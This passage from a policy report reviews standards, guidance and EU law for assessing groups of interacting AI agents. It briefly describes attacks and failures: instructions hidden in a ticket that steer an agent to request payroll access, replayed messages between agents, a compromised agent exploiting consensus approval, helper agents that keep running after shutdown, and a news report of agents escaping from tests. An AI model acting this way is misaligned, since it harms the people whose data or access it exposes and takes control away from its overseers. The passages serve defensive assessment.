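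SC 42 has also been writing ISO/IEC 42119, a series on testing AI systems that includes a part on red teaming. A multi-agent test procedure would fit naturally in that series if the committee chose to write one. Reid and colleagues' list of gaps from August 2026 suggests that nobody, including SC 42, had published such a procedure by then. The list doesn't rule out an early proposal in a working group, so anyone relying on this point should check the committee's current catalogue.

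### Europe, IEEE and the ITU

CEN and CENELEC, two of Europe's official standards bodies, have a joint committee called JTC 21 that is writing standards to support the EU's AI Act. Its drafts include prEN 18228 on risk management and prEN 18286 on quality management. In October 2025, prEN 18286 became the first of the drafts to go out for public comment. That month the two bodies also shortened their procedures for the delayed drafts, aiming to have them ready by the end of 2026. A harmonised standard gets its legal effect when the EU cites it in the Official Journal, so a company that needs one of these standards would need to check for that citation as well as the standard's status with CEN-CENELEC.

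JTC 21's European risk standard has to start from a product and the harm it could do to people's health, safety and fundamental rights, because the AI Act does, whereas ISO/IEC 42001 and 23894 start from an organisation and its objectives. The European approach brings the assessment closer to the running system, but it works best where one provider is responsible for one system and much less well for a marketplace of agents with twenty owners.

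ETSI, Europe's telecommunications standards body, has moved faster on security. In January 2026 it announced EN 304 223, which sets baseline cybersecurity requirements for AI models and systems under 13 principles, from design to the end of the system's life. Like NIST's overlays, the standard would help protect each agent and the connections between agents, but it doesn't set out how to measure errors that spread among agents that nobody has attacked.

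The IEEE, the engineers' association, has the longest history with multi-agent systems. FIPA, a group founded in 1996, wrote specifications for how software agents communicate and became an IEEE standards committee in 2005. Each FIPA message specifies a type of act, such as a request or a refusal, and can name an "ontology", the vocabulary that defines the words in the message. The grid agent that reported a substation as "stable" could have used that field to show that the word was an engineering term. The agent writing public announcements would still have had to look up the term and explain it correctly.

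FIPA's specifications never became the usual way to connect agents built on language models, which mostly exchange ordinary text. IEEE P3394, a project that began in 2023, covers an interface for these agents. A 2024 standard on fail-safe design for autonomous systems, IEEE 7009, could help a company design a shutdown test. Neither IEEE effort provides a method for assessing a group of agents as a whole.

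The ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, issues standards called "Recommendations" through its ITU-T branch. One of these, Y.3172 from 2019, describes how to fit machine learning into a communications network, including where the data comes from, where the model runs and which part of the network acts on the output. An assessor could use the same approach to define a system's boundary. Y.3172 gives no target failure rate, and it predates agents built on language models.

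### Protocols for connecting agents

Progress is quickest on protocols, mostly outside the traditional standards bodies. Two are widely used. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in 2024, connects an agent to tools and data. Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google released in 2025, connects one agent to another. Both companies have since handed their protocols to organisations under the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that looks after shared software.

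Under A2A, an agent publishes a "card" that describes its skills and how to contact it. When it receives a task, it can reply that it needs more input, as the travel company's booking agent should have done when the departure airport was missing. The protocol gives the agent a standard way to ask, but the model and its instructions determine whether it does.

A2A also lets agents work together without revealing their memory, tools or internal reasoning. This is reasonable between competitors and probably helped the protocol spread. But the protocol doesn't give an assessor access to the other party's logs, so a joint test still needs a separate agreement.

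MCP has a feature that lets an agent's tools request more information from the user during a task. NIST points out that an agent could use it to obtain passwords, and that the protocol includes a warning against using it for sensitive information. An assessor can turn such a warning into a test case by connecting the agent to a tool that requests a password and recording what happens.

The IETF, which maintains the internet's basic protocols, is working on several identity specifications, including Transaction Tokens, Web Bot Auth and WIMSE, which lets software prove its identity across different systems. The W3C, which does the same for the web, has published standards for digital credentials that somebody can check without contacting the issuer. A W3C community group is discussing protocols for agents, but such groups can't issue W3C standards.

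### The projects against the five tests

The last column of the table is a judgement about multi-agent assessment only, and several of these documents work well for their intended purposes. Committees outside NIST may have advanced a draft since the date shown.

| Body | Project | Stage | Subject | Which of the five tests it would meet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST | Multi-agent overlay (NISTIR 8605D) | Proposed, no draft by 20 October 2026 | Security controls for cooperating agents | Procedure and assessors, for security controls only |
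| NIST | Agent identity and authorisation | Potential project, taking comments | Who an agent is and what it may do | None, but helps to draw the boundary |
| NIST, NSA and CISA | Key practices for incidents | Published October 2026, voluntary | Incidents in training and testing | None, but its definitions could improve incident data |
| NIST | Attack taxonomy (SP 2400-102) | Draft, comments until 18 December 2026 | Names and types of attack | None, but helps testers choose cases |
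| White House task force | Minimum standards for internal controls | Due 31 January 2027 | Controls at large developers | Possibly assessors, for developers only |
| ISO/IEC SC 42 | ISO/IEC 42001 | Published 2023 | AI management systems | Assessors, for the management system only |
| ISO/IEC SC 42 | ISO/IEC 23894 and 42005 | Published 2023 and 2025 | Guidance on risk and impact assessment | None |
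| CEN-CENELEC JTC 21 | prEN 18228 and prEN 18286 | Drafts in 2025, due by the end of 2026 | Risk and quality management under the AI Act | Possibly assessors, for single systems |
| ETSI | EN 304 223 | Announced January 2026 | Baseline AI cybersecurity | None |
| IEEE | FIPA specifications and P3394 | In IEEE since 2005; begun 2023 | Messages and interfaces | None |
| ITU-T | Y.3172 | Published 2019 | Machine learning in networks | None, but helps to draw the boundary |
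| IETF | WIMSE, Transaction Tokens, Web Bot Auth | In development | Identity and delegation | None, but helps to draw the boundary |
| Linux Foundation | MCP and A2A | In use | Connections to tools and other agents | None, but makes joint tests easier to set up |

No project in the table would meet the tests for validity or for an acceptance threshold. Meeting either test requires research that a drafting committee can't easily do. NIST is better placed than most of these bodies to attempt that research because it runs its own evaluations, but its published plans for agents put security and identity first.

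## What do government guidance and industry frameworks offer in the meantime?

Companies that can't wait for the standards bodies can use documents on interacting agents published since early 2025 by government agencies, a university centre, a security non-profit and an insurance start-up. These documents are most useful on controls, but none gives a way to work out how often a group of agents will still fail once the controls are in place.

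### Testing agents together

IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) covers groups of agents in some detail. IMDA, Singapore's regulator for media and digital technology, launched it in January and published version 1.5 on 20 May, after comments from more than 60 companies. Companies can choose whether to follow it but remain legally accountable for what their agents do, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*.

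The May version added a section on multi-agent risks. The section uses the Cooperative AI Foundation's three categories (miscoordination, conflict and collusion) and adds "agent sprawl", in which a company loses track of the agents it has created. IMDA's example of conflict is a customer support agent that offers refunds to close complaints quickly while a revenue protection agent blocks them.

IMDA advises companies to test agents "individually and together", looking for competition between agents and for what happens to the others when an attacker takes over one. It also recommends repeating each test, varying the inputs slightly and working in an environment close to the real one. This is much the same approach as Gradient's, but IMDA doesn't specify how many runs to do or how to report the results, so two companies could follow the advice and still produce results that can't be compared.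 The launch statement from Singapore's digital ministry (MDDI), *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, says IMDA is also writing guidelines for testing agentic applications, which could supply some of the missing procedure.

One of the framework's case studies is already close to a repeatable test. Knovel Engineering, an AI consultancy, checked whether an internal system at the property company City Developments would reveal business data to staff not authorised to see it. The test used seven user accounts and four subject areas. A tester logged in with access to one area and gradually steered the conversation towards another, for example from property to a hotel's fourth-quarter revenue. Knovel then compared the answers with those an authorised account received. A help desk could use the same design to look for leaks through its agents' shared ticket history.

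The other main government document is the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). CISA (2026), the US cyber security agency, released it on 1 May with partner agencies from the Five Eyes countries (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US). In one of its scenarios, planning, retrieval and execution agents keep handing each other vague subtasks until the system runs short of resources. Some steps fail, agents invent the missing results, and other agents accept them as true. One agent then selects a malicious tool, which spreads false information further. The agencies trace the failure to the way the agents are connected rather than to a single bug.

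They recommend chaos testing, a form of fault injection, and red-team exercises on groups of agents. Testers should also check whether an agent behaves differently when other agents are present. All exchanges between agents should go into a unified audit log, and agents should have no write access to logs.

The agencies also recommend System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a safety engineering method that treats accidents as failures of control. The analyst lists the commands in a system and asks how each could cause harm if it were missing, wrong, badly timed or in force for too long. For example, the help desk's "grant access" command could take effect before the manager's approval arrives or remain in force after a contractor has left. Either can happen without a faulty agent, so the method suits failures that component tests miss. It identifies failure modes but doesn't measure how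 often they occur.

### What to do while evaluation methods mature

The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners consider reliable validation of agents' security "nearly impossible" because test results may change with small differences in wording or between scenarios, and the tests only partly reproduce real deployment.

The guidance advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, and to consider whether a simpler tool would do. Organisations should give agents more access and independence in stages, and take it back after failures. Until standards and evaluation methods mature, they should assume that agents may behave unexpectedly and put resilience, reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency.

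IMDA is more permissive. In another of its case studies, an agent at the data privacy company Terminal 3 runs the monthly payroll. The agent sees only reference numbers for employees, while secure hardware holds their salaries and bank details. The hardware also blocks any action outside the limits the human resources director sets for that month. These controls are strong, but payroll is not a low-risk, non-sensitive task, so a multinational could not follow both documents here.

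The Five Eyes guidance isn't entirely consistent either, because it also contains controls for high-stakes actions. The agencies suggest approval by several agents when the stakes are moderate, and by a person as well when they are high. Because models tend to share errors, three approving agents built on the same model could add very little protection. The agencies warn that a compromised agent can exploit consensus mechanisms, but they set no rule for how different the approvers should be.

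### Checkpoints and shutdown when agents delegate

UC Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity published its Agentic AI Risk-Management Standards Profile in February 2026. Nada Madkour, Jessica Newman and four colleagues wrote it, according to PPC Land's *UC Berkeley unveils framework as AI agents threaten to outrun oversight* (2026). The profile is guidance rather than a standard, and it extends NIST's voluntary AI risk framework to agents.

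Stanford Law School's *Kill Switches Don't Work If the Agent Writes the Policy* (2026) calls the profile the most comprehensive public framework for managing agents' risks, but argues that its controls don't suit agents that delegate work. By this account, the profile covers collusion and misinformation that spreads between agents. It recommends defining levels of autonomy, limiting permissions, preparing an emergency shutdown and adding human checkpoints, which might take effect after a certain time without supervision or a certain number of calls to other software.

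Such checkpoints can come too late. Suppose a person reviews the help desk's work after every 20 calls, and the account agent opens the payroll system to a contractor on the sixth. The reviewer finds out 14 calls later. Requiring approval before the agent grants access would have stopped it.

Shutdown has a similar problem, because stopping an agent doesn't stop the agents it has started. If the diagnosis agent has given two helper agents their own credentials, both can keep running after the company shuts down the diagnosis agent.

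The point about shutdown is stronger than the one about checkpoints. The latter is somewhat overstated, since the profile also includes a trigger for requests outside an agent's scope, and a company could apply that trigger before the agent acts. The critic proposes their own catalogue of 48 controls instead, which includes approval gates, spending limits and a way to isolate an agent and reverse its changes. These controls seem better suited to delegation, but the article includes no test results for them. A company would still need to test shutdown in its own sandbox.

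### One threat from identification to control

OWASP, a non-profit best known for its lists of common security flaws in web applications, released its Top 10 for Agentic Applications in December 2025. Hundreds of people contributed, and the review board included members from NIST, Microsoft and the Alan Turing Institute (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, 2025). Two of the ten risks, insecure communication between agents (ASI07) and cascading failures (ASI08), are mainly about interacting agents. According to SC Media, the symptoms of a cascade that OWASP describes include rapid spread and feedback, which monitoring teams can look for.

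A list of risks still has to be applied to a particular system. OWASP's *Multi-Agentic system Threat Modeling Guide v1.0* (2025) does this for multi-agent systems. Threat modelling means working out how somebody could attack a system and what would stop them. The guide uses a method called MAESTRO, which Huang introduced in *Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework* (2025), published on the website of the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group. With MAESTRO, analysts divide a system into layers, such as the models, the data and the infrastructure, and look for threats within each layer and between layers.

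MAESTRO's *Quickstart*, from a separate reference based on the OWASP guide, reduces the work to five steps that take 30 minutes. For the help desk, they might go like this:

1. Business context: the company decides that its worst outcome is a stranger in the payroll system.
2. Layers: it maps the three agents' models, the ticket history, the staff directory and the queue that carries messages between agents.
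3. Trust boundaries: it notices that the account agent obeys any message in the queue that appears to come from the diagnosis agent.
4. Threats: an intruder could copy a genuine request to give a contractor payroll access, and send it again after the company has withdrawn the access.
5. Mitigations: the company chooses controls that make the account agent reject the copy.

This threat belongs under ASI07. *OWASP Top 10 Agentic Applications*, a summary by the security company Aikido, lists controls that include mutual TLS, signed messages and protection against replay. With mutual TLS, which the Five Eyes agencies also recommend, both sides prove their identity before they exchange any messages. A signature shows whether anyone has altered a message. To prevent replay, each message can carry a one-time number and an expiry time, and the account agent refuses any number it has seen before.

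The company should then check that the controls work. In the sandbox, testers can send a copied message, an altered one and one from an agent that isn't on the company's register. The account agent should reject all three.

Some risk remains even if it does. An attacker could hide instructions in a ticket that lead the real diagnosis agent to request payroll access. The request would be new and correctly signed, so the company would also need the entitlement check described earlier. Honest errors would also get through, because a signed message that calls a substation "stable" is as easy to misread as an unsigned one.

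There is also less evidence for the two multi-agent entries, ASI07 and ASI08, than for most of the list. In their launch announcement, Sotiropoulos and colleagues name a real incident or exploit for six of the ten risks, but not for these two. They insist that none of the ten is theoretical, but it is harder to judge how much effort to spend on a threat without a public case to learn from.

OWASP has since added two tools. Its *GenAI Security Industry Framework Crosswalk* (2026) links 51 vulnerabilities to controls in 25 frameworks, including those of NIST and ISO. This can save a company from repeating work, but a control listed in the crosswalk may still fail in the company's own system. OWASP (2026) also announced that it had received the Agent Control Standard as a donation. OWASP's *Agent Control Standard (ACS)* defines how agent platforms let safety policies take effect while agents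 are running, which makes it closer to a technical protocol than to a standard for risk assessment.

### What an AIUC-1 certificate covers

AIUC-1 is the only one of these frameworks with an established certification scheme for agents. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up that also works on insurance for AI agents, issues it and updates the requirements every quarter, far faster than ISO's process. Accredited firms carry out the audits, and the first of them was Schellman, an established compliance auditor.

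Resilient Cyber's *AIUC-1*, an article in a newsletter for security practitioners, welcomes the scheme because an outside assessor can verify its safeguards. Nine of the scheme's requirements concern security, including testing against attacks, enforcing access rights and preventing unauthorised actions by agents. Another requires vendors to stop one customer's data from reaching another customer. SOC 2, a common type of audit for cloud services, covers the separation of customers' data in the infrastructure, but not what an agent does with data already in its context. The AIUC-1 requirement is therefore relevant to the leaks between users that make shared agents risky.

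Vendors also have to keep logs of the AI system's processes, actions and outputs to help investigate incidents and explain what the system did. With several agents, a log of each one's actions may not be enough. If the account agent opens the payroll system, an investigator needs to find the diagnosis agent's message that led to that action, and the ticket that led to the message.

The certificate applies to a vendor's product. If the product contains three agents, tests of the complete product also cover the handoffs between them. But if a company buys a certified diagnosis agent from one vendor and a certified account agent from another, each audit covers only one agent, and the connection between them remains untested unless the company tests it. Certification therefore has the same weakness as testing each agent separately when customers assemble the system themselves.

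The link with insurance could improve the scheme over time. An insurer loses money when the agents it covers fail, so it has reason to want meaningful tests, and its claims records could provide incident data. But the issuer also needs vendors to seek certification, which gives it a reason to avoid making the tests too hard. A buyer should ask to see the test results and the scope of the audit as well as the certificate.

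### The frameworks against the five tests

The table applies the five tests of maturity only to groups of agents. Its entries are judgements, and a document with a low result can still be good guidance.

| Document | Agreed boundary | Repeatable procedure | Evidence of validity | Acceptance threshold | Independent assessors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore framework | Partly, through a central register of agents | No, general advice on joint tests | No, but calls for realistic tests | No, each organisation decides | No |
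| Five Eyes guidance | Partly, through a register and STPA | No, names methods without fixing the steps | No, and stresses the limits of current tests | No, only a restriction to low-risk tasks | No scheme, but advises third-party reviews |
| Berkeley profile | No, an agent's scope can change | No | No | No, only triggers for human review | No |
| OWASP Top 10 and threat-modelling guide | Partly, through layers and trust boundaries | For finding threats, not for measuring risk | No | No | No |
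| AIUC-1 | Yes for a product, no for a customer's combination | Partly, for a product | Little public evidence | Requirements to meet, but no failure rate for a group | Yes, for a product |

### Where they agree and where they fall silent

IMDA and the Five Eyes agencies agree on four basic measures: give agents the least access they need, have a person approve consequential actions, keep detailed logs, and introduce agents gradually. The Berkeley profile includes at least the first two, and AIUC-1 also has requirements on access and logs. These measures are sensible and mostly come from ordinary security practice. But the documents draw on each other, so their agreement is less independent than it looks. IMDA cites OWASP and Gradient, the Five Eyes agencies refer readers to OWASP and NIST, and a NIST scientist sat on OWASP's review board.

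IMDA and the Five Eyes agencies offer different ways to keep human approval effective, and a company could easily adopt both. IMDA suggests tracking how often reviewers reject an agent's proposals and how long they take, because a reviewer who approves everything within seconds may have stopped reading. The Five Eyes agencies insist that the system's designers or operators, never the agent, decide when approval is necessary.

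Joint testing between organisations gets much less attention. IMDA acknowledges that testing becomes harder when a company can't see inside the other party's system. It advises companies to write security and performance obligations into contracts, ask vendors for logs, and restrict the agent's task if the answers are unsatisfactory. This advice is practical for dealing with a supplier but doesn't help much with a stranger's agent on the open web, where there is no contract. Casper and Mindermann found that responsibility for managing agents' risks is spread across developers, deployers, cloud platforms and open-source projects, so even a careful deployer depends on other parties' controls.

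The Five Eyes agencies and IMDA both want evidence that controls work, but their documents don't specify how much is enough. The Five Eyes agencies want regular attempts to get around safeguards, and IMDA wants companies to attempt forbidden actions before deployment.

### Are such frameworks sufficient for practice?

Supporters of these frameworks have a reasonable case. Sotiropoulos and colleagues present OWASP's list as a source of "actionable mitigations", which is accurate, since a team can start with a threat and have a control to test the same day. Most companies also have obvious weaknesses to fix before precise measurement would be useful. For example, a company does not need to know a failure rate to see that its agents should not all use the same administrator password.

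A list of controls doesn't show how much risk remains. Suppose that without controls, 4% of the help desk's tickets would end with access going to the wrong person. An automatic entitlement check stops 80% of these errors, which leaves 0.8%. A technician then catches 55% of the rest, so 0.36% get through, and the company meets its limit of 0.5%. But if the technician looks up entitlements in the same outdated directory as the automatic check, the technician may catch none of them. The rate would then stay at 0.8% and the company would miss its limit, even though a checklist would show the same two controls.

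A successful deployment in IMDA's framework has the same gap. Dayos, an automation company, replaced its own IT ticketing system with an agent. It scored each type of ticket by how much harm a mistake could do, whether somebody could undo it, and whether human review was realistic. The agent now handles about 60% of tickets without an engineer, and a reviewer checks a sample every two weeks. An engineer approves the agent's proposed fix for another 30%, and the agent doesn't touch the remaining 10%. The design is careful, but the case study reports only savings of $121,000 a year in licence fees, not an error rate. It also places "access requests" in the automated group and "permission modifications" in the group that the agent may not touch. A contractor's request for payroll access could belong to either, so the remaining risk depends on how the agent classifies the ticket.

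People outside the company have even less basis for assessing its agents. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) points out that boards, customers and examiners depend on a financial institution's own judgement and its description of its agents, because the industry has no shared way to validate or compare them. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026), which matches categories of AI risk to existing frameworks, includes coordination failures and cascades among agents in its agentic category. It found little coverage of that category beyond OWASP, AIUC-1 and a Cloud Security Alliance profile, so auditors also have few frameworks to work from.

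How serious this is depends on what a control does. Some controls cap the harm, and a company can rely on them without knowing how often its agents fail. If software limits the travel company's booking agent to 20 tickets a day at no more than $1,000 each, the agent can't spend more than $20,000 a day, even if it gets every ticket wrong. The company only has to confirm that the limit holds and that it could bear the loss. The Five Eyes agencies' emphasis on reversibility and containment makes most sense as a preference for controls that limit harm in this way.

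Other controls make failures rarer without limiting the damage from each one. For example, a company can instruct an agent to keep medical details private, but it can't take the information back once a colleague has read it. The company therefore needs to know how often the control fails, and a framework that only recommends the control doesn't provide that information. The existing frameworks are probably enough for low-risk, reversible tasks under one organisation's control, but they are not enough for a company that has to show that serious, irreversible failures between agents are rare.

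## What does the law require when no standard says how to assess the system?

A legal duty to control a risk usually applies even when there is no standard way to measure it. Suppose a retailer in the EU uses three linked agents to handle job applications. A reading agent from one vendor summarises each CV, a ranking agent from a second vendor scores the summaries, and the retailer's own scheduling agent invites the ten highest scorers to an interview. The reading agent leaves out personal circumstances, so two years of parental leave appear in the summary as an unexplained gap. The ranking agent gives lower scores to applicants with unexplained gaps. As a result, more women than men lose interviews, even though every summary is accurate and the ranking agent gives identical summaries identical scores.

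EU equality law already prohibits this outcome unless the retailer can justify it, and the AI Act will add a duty to look for such risks in advance. Neither law contains a test for three linked agents. Without a standard, the retailer has no presumption of conformity, a legal shortcut for proving that it complies. It also can't compare the two vendors' test results and must guess how strictly a regulator will judge its own tests.

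### The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems

The Act's most demanding rules apply to "high-risk" systems. Some of these are regulated products, such as medical devices, or parts of them. Others have a use listed in Annex III, such as hiring, credit scoring or grading exams. Resetting passwords and booking flights are not on the list, so these rules probably would not apply to the help desk or the travel assistant.

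The Act distinguishes the provider, who develops a system and puts it on the market or into service, from the deployer, who uses it at work.

| Duty | Who has it | What the Act requires | A question for the hiring agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk management (Article 9) | Provider | Identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, reduce them, and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable | What does the ranking agent do when a summary leaves something out? |
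| Human oversight (Article 14) | Provider | Design the system so that people can understand its limits, override it and stop it | Can a recruiter see the original CV next to the score? |
| Accuracy and robustness (Article 15) | Provider | Achieve and declare an appropriate level of accuracy, and limit errors that come from interaction with people or other systems | Does the declared accuracy describe one agent or all three together? |
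| Use (Article 26) | Deployer | Follow the instructions, give oversight to competent people, monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months and report serious incidents | Who would notice that fewer women are getting interviews? |

Article 9 comes close to meeting the fourth test of maturity, an acceptance threshold fixed in advance. Providers have to test against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that they defined beforehand, but they choose the thresholds themselves, and the Act requires only that these be appropriate to the system's purpose. For example, if 20% of men and 17% of women get an interview, the women's rate is 85% of the men's. The system would pass if the provider had set the minimum at 80%, but fail if it had chosen 90%.

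### The dates in December 2026

EUR-Lex, the EU's database of legislation, lists the AI Act as in force, but many of its duties don't apply yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI (*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*) postponed the Act's high-risk duties shortly before most of them were due to start on 2 August 2026. The recitals cite late standards and delays in setting up national authorities as the reasons.

| Date | What starts to apply |
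|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The first prohibited practices |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for developers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules, including the duty to make sure people know they are dealing with AI |
| 2 December 2026 | Bans on AI systems that make non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material, and marking of synthetic content by systems already on the market before August |
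| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for the uses in Annex III |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in products such as medical devices |

AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a guide from Slovenia's communications regulator, notes that the delay for marking synthetic content doesn't apply to the other transparency duties. A company's customer-service agent must therefore already meet those duties, even though it is not high-risk.

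The retailer has no high-risk duties under the Act until 2 December 2027, but they will start then even if the standards are late again. Systems already in use by that date get a grace period that lasts until their design changes significantly, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. Under the amendment, further units of the same model also get the grace period as long as the design stays the same. A company therefore has a reason to finish its hiring system in November 2027 and leave the design alone, even when adding a better check might be safer.

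### What a harmonised standard would change

Under Article 40, a provider that follows a harmonised standard gets a presumption of conformity with the requirements the standard covers. If an authority questions the hiring system, the provider can show that it followed the standard, and the authority then needs evidence that the system still breaks the rules. Without such a standard, the provider has to persuade the authority that its scenarios, threshold and number of runs were suitable.

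The draft European standards due by the end of 2026 would not fully solve this problem for groups of agents. A provider could follow a risk management standard and be presumed to comply with Article 9, even though the standard contains no agreed way to test a handoff between agents. The presumption would then show mainly that the provider had followed a sound process.

A system can usually go on the market even if no standard says how to assess it. For hiring and most other uses in Annex III, Article 43 lets providers assess their own systems whether or not they follow a standard. Biometric systems are the main exception. A facial recognition provider that hasn't applied harmonised standards or an official substitute has to go to a notified body, an assessor approved by a public authority.

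Without standards, some product manufacturers also can't assess their own products. EU toy law, for example, lets a manufacturer assess its own toys if it follows harmonised standards. Under the amended Article 43, the maker of a toy with high-risk AI can do this only if it has also followed standards or common specifications that cover all the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Until those exist, it needs an outside assessor. The Omnibus lists codes for the technologies that such assessors are competent to examine, but "Agentic AI" appears only as an example in a category for emerging technologies. Groups of agents have no code of their own, so a company can't tell from the code whether an assessor has examined such a group.

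Providers have a few alternatives to a harmonised standard:

- The Commission can adopt common specifications under Article 41 if the standards bodies don't deliver. These create the same presumption, but in July 2026 the European Union gave their late arrival as another reason for the delay.
- A provider can design its own method and document why it meets the requirements. Since the Act refers to the "generally acknowledged state of the art", published methods such as the Gradient Institute's could help to justify the choice.
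- The Commission has to write guidelines on the high-risk requirements and on the duties of providers and deployers. Guidelines explain how the Commission reads the law but create no presumption.
- A system that meets the EU's Cyber Resilience Act can count as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements. This would do nothing for the women who lost interviews.

Authorities can also start enforcing rules before anyone has settled how they apply. According to Reuters, Bloomberg reported on 4 December 2026 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as that month, after agents from both companies had escaped from tests. The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers think a research exemption covers such tests. The companies may therefore have to defend their testing before anybody knows whether the Act applied to it.

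### What counts as the system

The Act defines an AI system broadly, as a machine-based system that has some autonomy and infers from its inputs how to generate outputs. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), a legal analysis, concludes that most agents meet the definition. But the definition doesn't settle whether three linked agents are one system or three. Annex IV requires technical documentation to describe how a system interacts with other AI systems "that are not part of the AI system itself", so the provider has to determine where the system's boundary lies.

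Whether the law treats each hiring agent separately matters because Article 6 exempts some systems that perform only a narrow procedural task or prepare for a decision. If it did, the first vendor could argue that summarising CVs only prepares for a decision, and the agent that removed the parental leave might escape the high-risk rules.

The European Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk classification, published on 19 May 2026, would probably defeat this argument. According to *Boiling the Frog* (2026), a benchmark paper on agent safety, the draft treats several AI systems as a single high-risk system if linked actions connect them in one use. The guidelines aren't binding, even in final form, and a company relying on them should check whether the Commission has adopted or changed the draft.

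*Boiling the Frog* goes further and suggests that this reading could make all general-purpose models high-risk. That seems too broad, because the Act has separate rules for models and systems, and classification depends on what a system is for. A model that ranks job applicants at one company and writes advertisements at another is part of a high-risk system only at the first.

The draft reading works well when one company has chosen all the agents. It becomes awkward if applicants send their own agents to fill in forms and answer the retailer's questions. Those agents' actions are also linked to the hiring decision, but the retailer can't document their design or test them. It would probably be sensible to exclude them from the hiring system and treat them as part of the environment it has to cope with, but neither the Act's definition nor the rule about linked actions makes that distinction.

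Maran, Gealy and Bisconti (2026) suggest in *AI Agents Under EU Law* that a provider's first task is to make an exhaustive inventory of an agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and the people it affects, which they consider more important than classifying its architecture. This is good practical advice, because a list of who receives the summaries is useful wherever a regulator later draws the boundary.

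### Who is the provider

The Act defines the provider as whoever develops a system, or has it developed, and then markets it or puts it into service under its own name. This includes a company that builds a system for its own use. The retailer chose the three agents, wrote the connections between them and runs the result, so it is probably the provider of the whole hiring system as well as its deployer. If a consultancy had assembled the agents and sold them as one product, the consultancy would be the provider and the retailer only the deployer.

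It is harder to say whether a system is high-risk when a recruiter tells a general-purpose agent to filter applications. According to *Regulating AI Agents*, the draft guidelines treat a general-purpose system as high-risk unless its provider explicitly limits its purpose and excludes high-risk uses in all the relevant materials. A disclaimer in the terms of service isn't enough if those materials indicate that such uses are feasible and foreseeable.

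If the vendor advertises its agent to recruiters, the vendor is the provider. If the vendor has consistently excluded hiring and the recruiter uses the agent for it anyway, Article 25 can make the recruiter's employer the provider, because the employer has changed the system's intended purpose. *Boiling the Frog* uses much the same example but places the provider's duties on the vendor of the general-purpose agent, which seems right only in the first case.

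A company that takes over as provider of an existing system needs information that only its vendors have, and the Omnibus strengthened the duty to supply it. The initial provider has to hand over sufficient documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give targeted technical access for testing. Suppliers of parts for a high-risk system also have to agree in writing what information and access they will provide. A company that breaches either duty can now be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for a large company.

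The retailer would need these things to test how the ranking agent treats gaps, but the duties have two large exceptions. The first duty doesn't apply to an initial provider that clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. Cautious vendors therefore have a reason to exclude every high-risk use. If they do, the company that connects their agents has all the duties and less of the information. The second duty doesn't cover suppliers that publish tools or components under a free and open-source licence, unless they supply a general-purpose model. A company that builds its system on an open-source agent framework will therefore have to do much of the investigation itself.

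### When a new agent is a substantial modification

A system that has passed a conformity assessment needs a new one after a "substantial modification". If a company other than the provider makes the change, it becomes the provider. Article 3(23) defines the term as a change that the provider didn't foresee or plan in the initial assessment, and that either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the intended purpose. Three changes to the hiring system show how this might work:

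- The retailer adds a translation agent that the initial assessment already covered. The provider planned the change, so it isn't a substantial modification.
- The retailer adds an agent that searches applicants' social media and passes its findings to the ranking agent. Nobody planned this, and it creates new risks of discrimination, so it almost certainly is one.
- The second vendor updates the model behind the ranking agent. If nobody planned for the update, the answer depends on whether the new model treats gaps or other details differently.

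In the last case, the retailer has to test the linked agents to find out whether the law requires a new assessment, but it has no standard test to use.

Most scholarly work on this question deals with changes to a single model. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) attributes part of the uncertainty to the unclear line between a model and a system. It cites a proposal by Hacker and Holweg (2025) to treat new system prompts and minor fine-tuning as insubstantial, and heavier retraining or jailbreaking as substantial. Sorting changes by technique is convenient for developers, but adding an agent may not change any of the models, so the social media agent could look like a small change.

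A test based on technique is also easy to get around. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025), which examines ways to avoid the Act's duties, describes a deployer that adapts a system through prompts instead of fine-tuning to argue that it made no substantial modification. The prompts may have the same effect on the system's behaviour as fine-tuning would. The definition in Article 3(23) is better suited to groups of agents because it concerns the effect of a change.

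Agents can also change without anyone modifying them. For example, the ranking agent might keep notes on which candidates managers liked and gradually begin to favour people from two universities. The Act accepts continued learning if the provider determined the changes in advance and documented them. Maran and colleagues conclude that high-risk agents can't currently meet the Act's essential requirements if their behaviour drifts untraceably. A provider could trace much of the ranking agent's drift by saving each version of the notes and rerunning a fixed set of CVs every week, but it would still have to decide how much drift to accept.

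The end of the grace period for older systems depends on the same question. A recital in the original Act treats a "significant change" in design as equivalent in substance to a substantial modification. Adding the social media agent in January 2028 could therefore bring the whole hiring system under the high-risk rules immediately.

### Banking in the United States and Singapore

US banking regulators have left AI agents out of their main guidance on models for now. The OCC, which regulates national banks, issued *Model Risk Management* (2026) on 17 April to replace 2011 guidance on how banks should develop, validate and monitor models. The new version excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". The Federal Reserve issued the same guidance in *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), and both documents describe it as most relevant to banks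 with more than $30 billion in assets.

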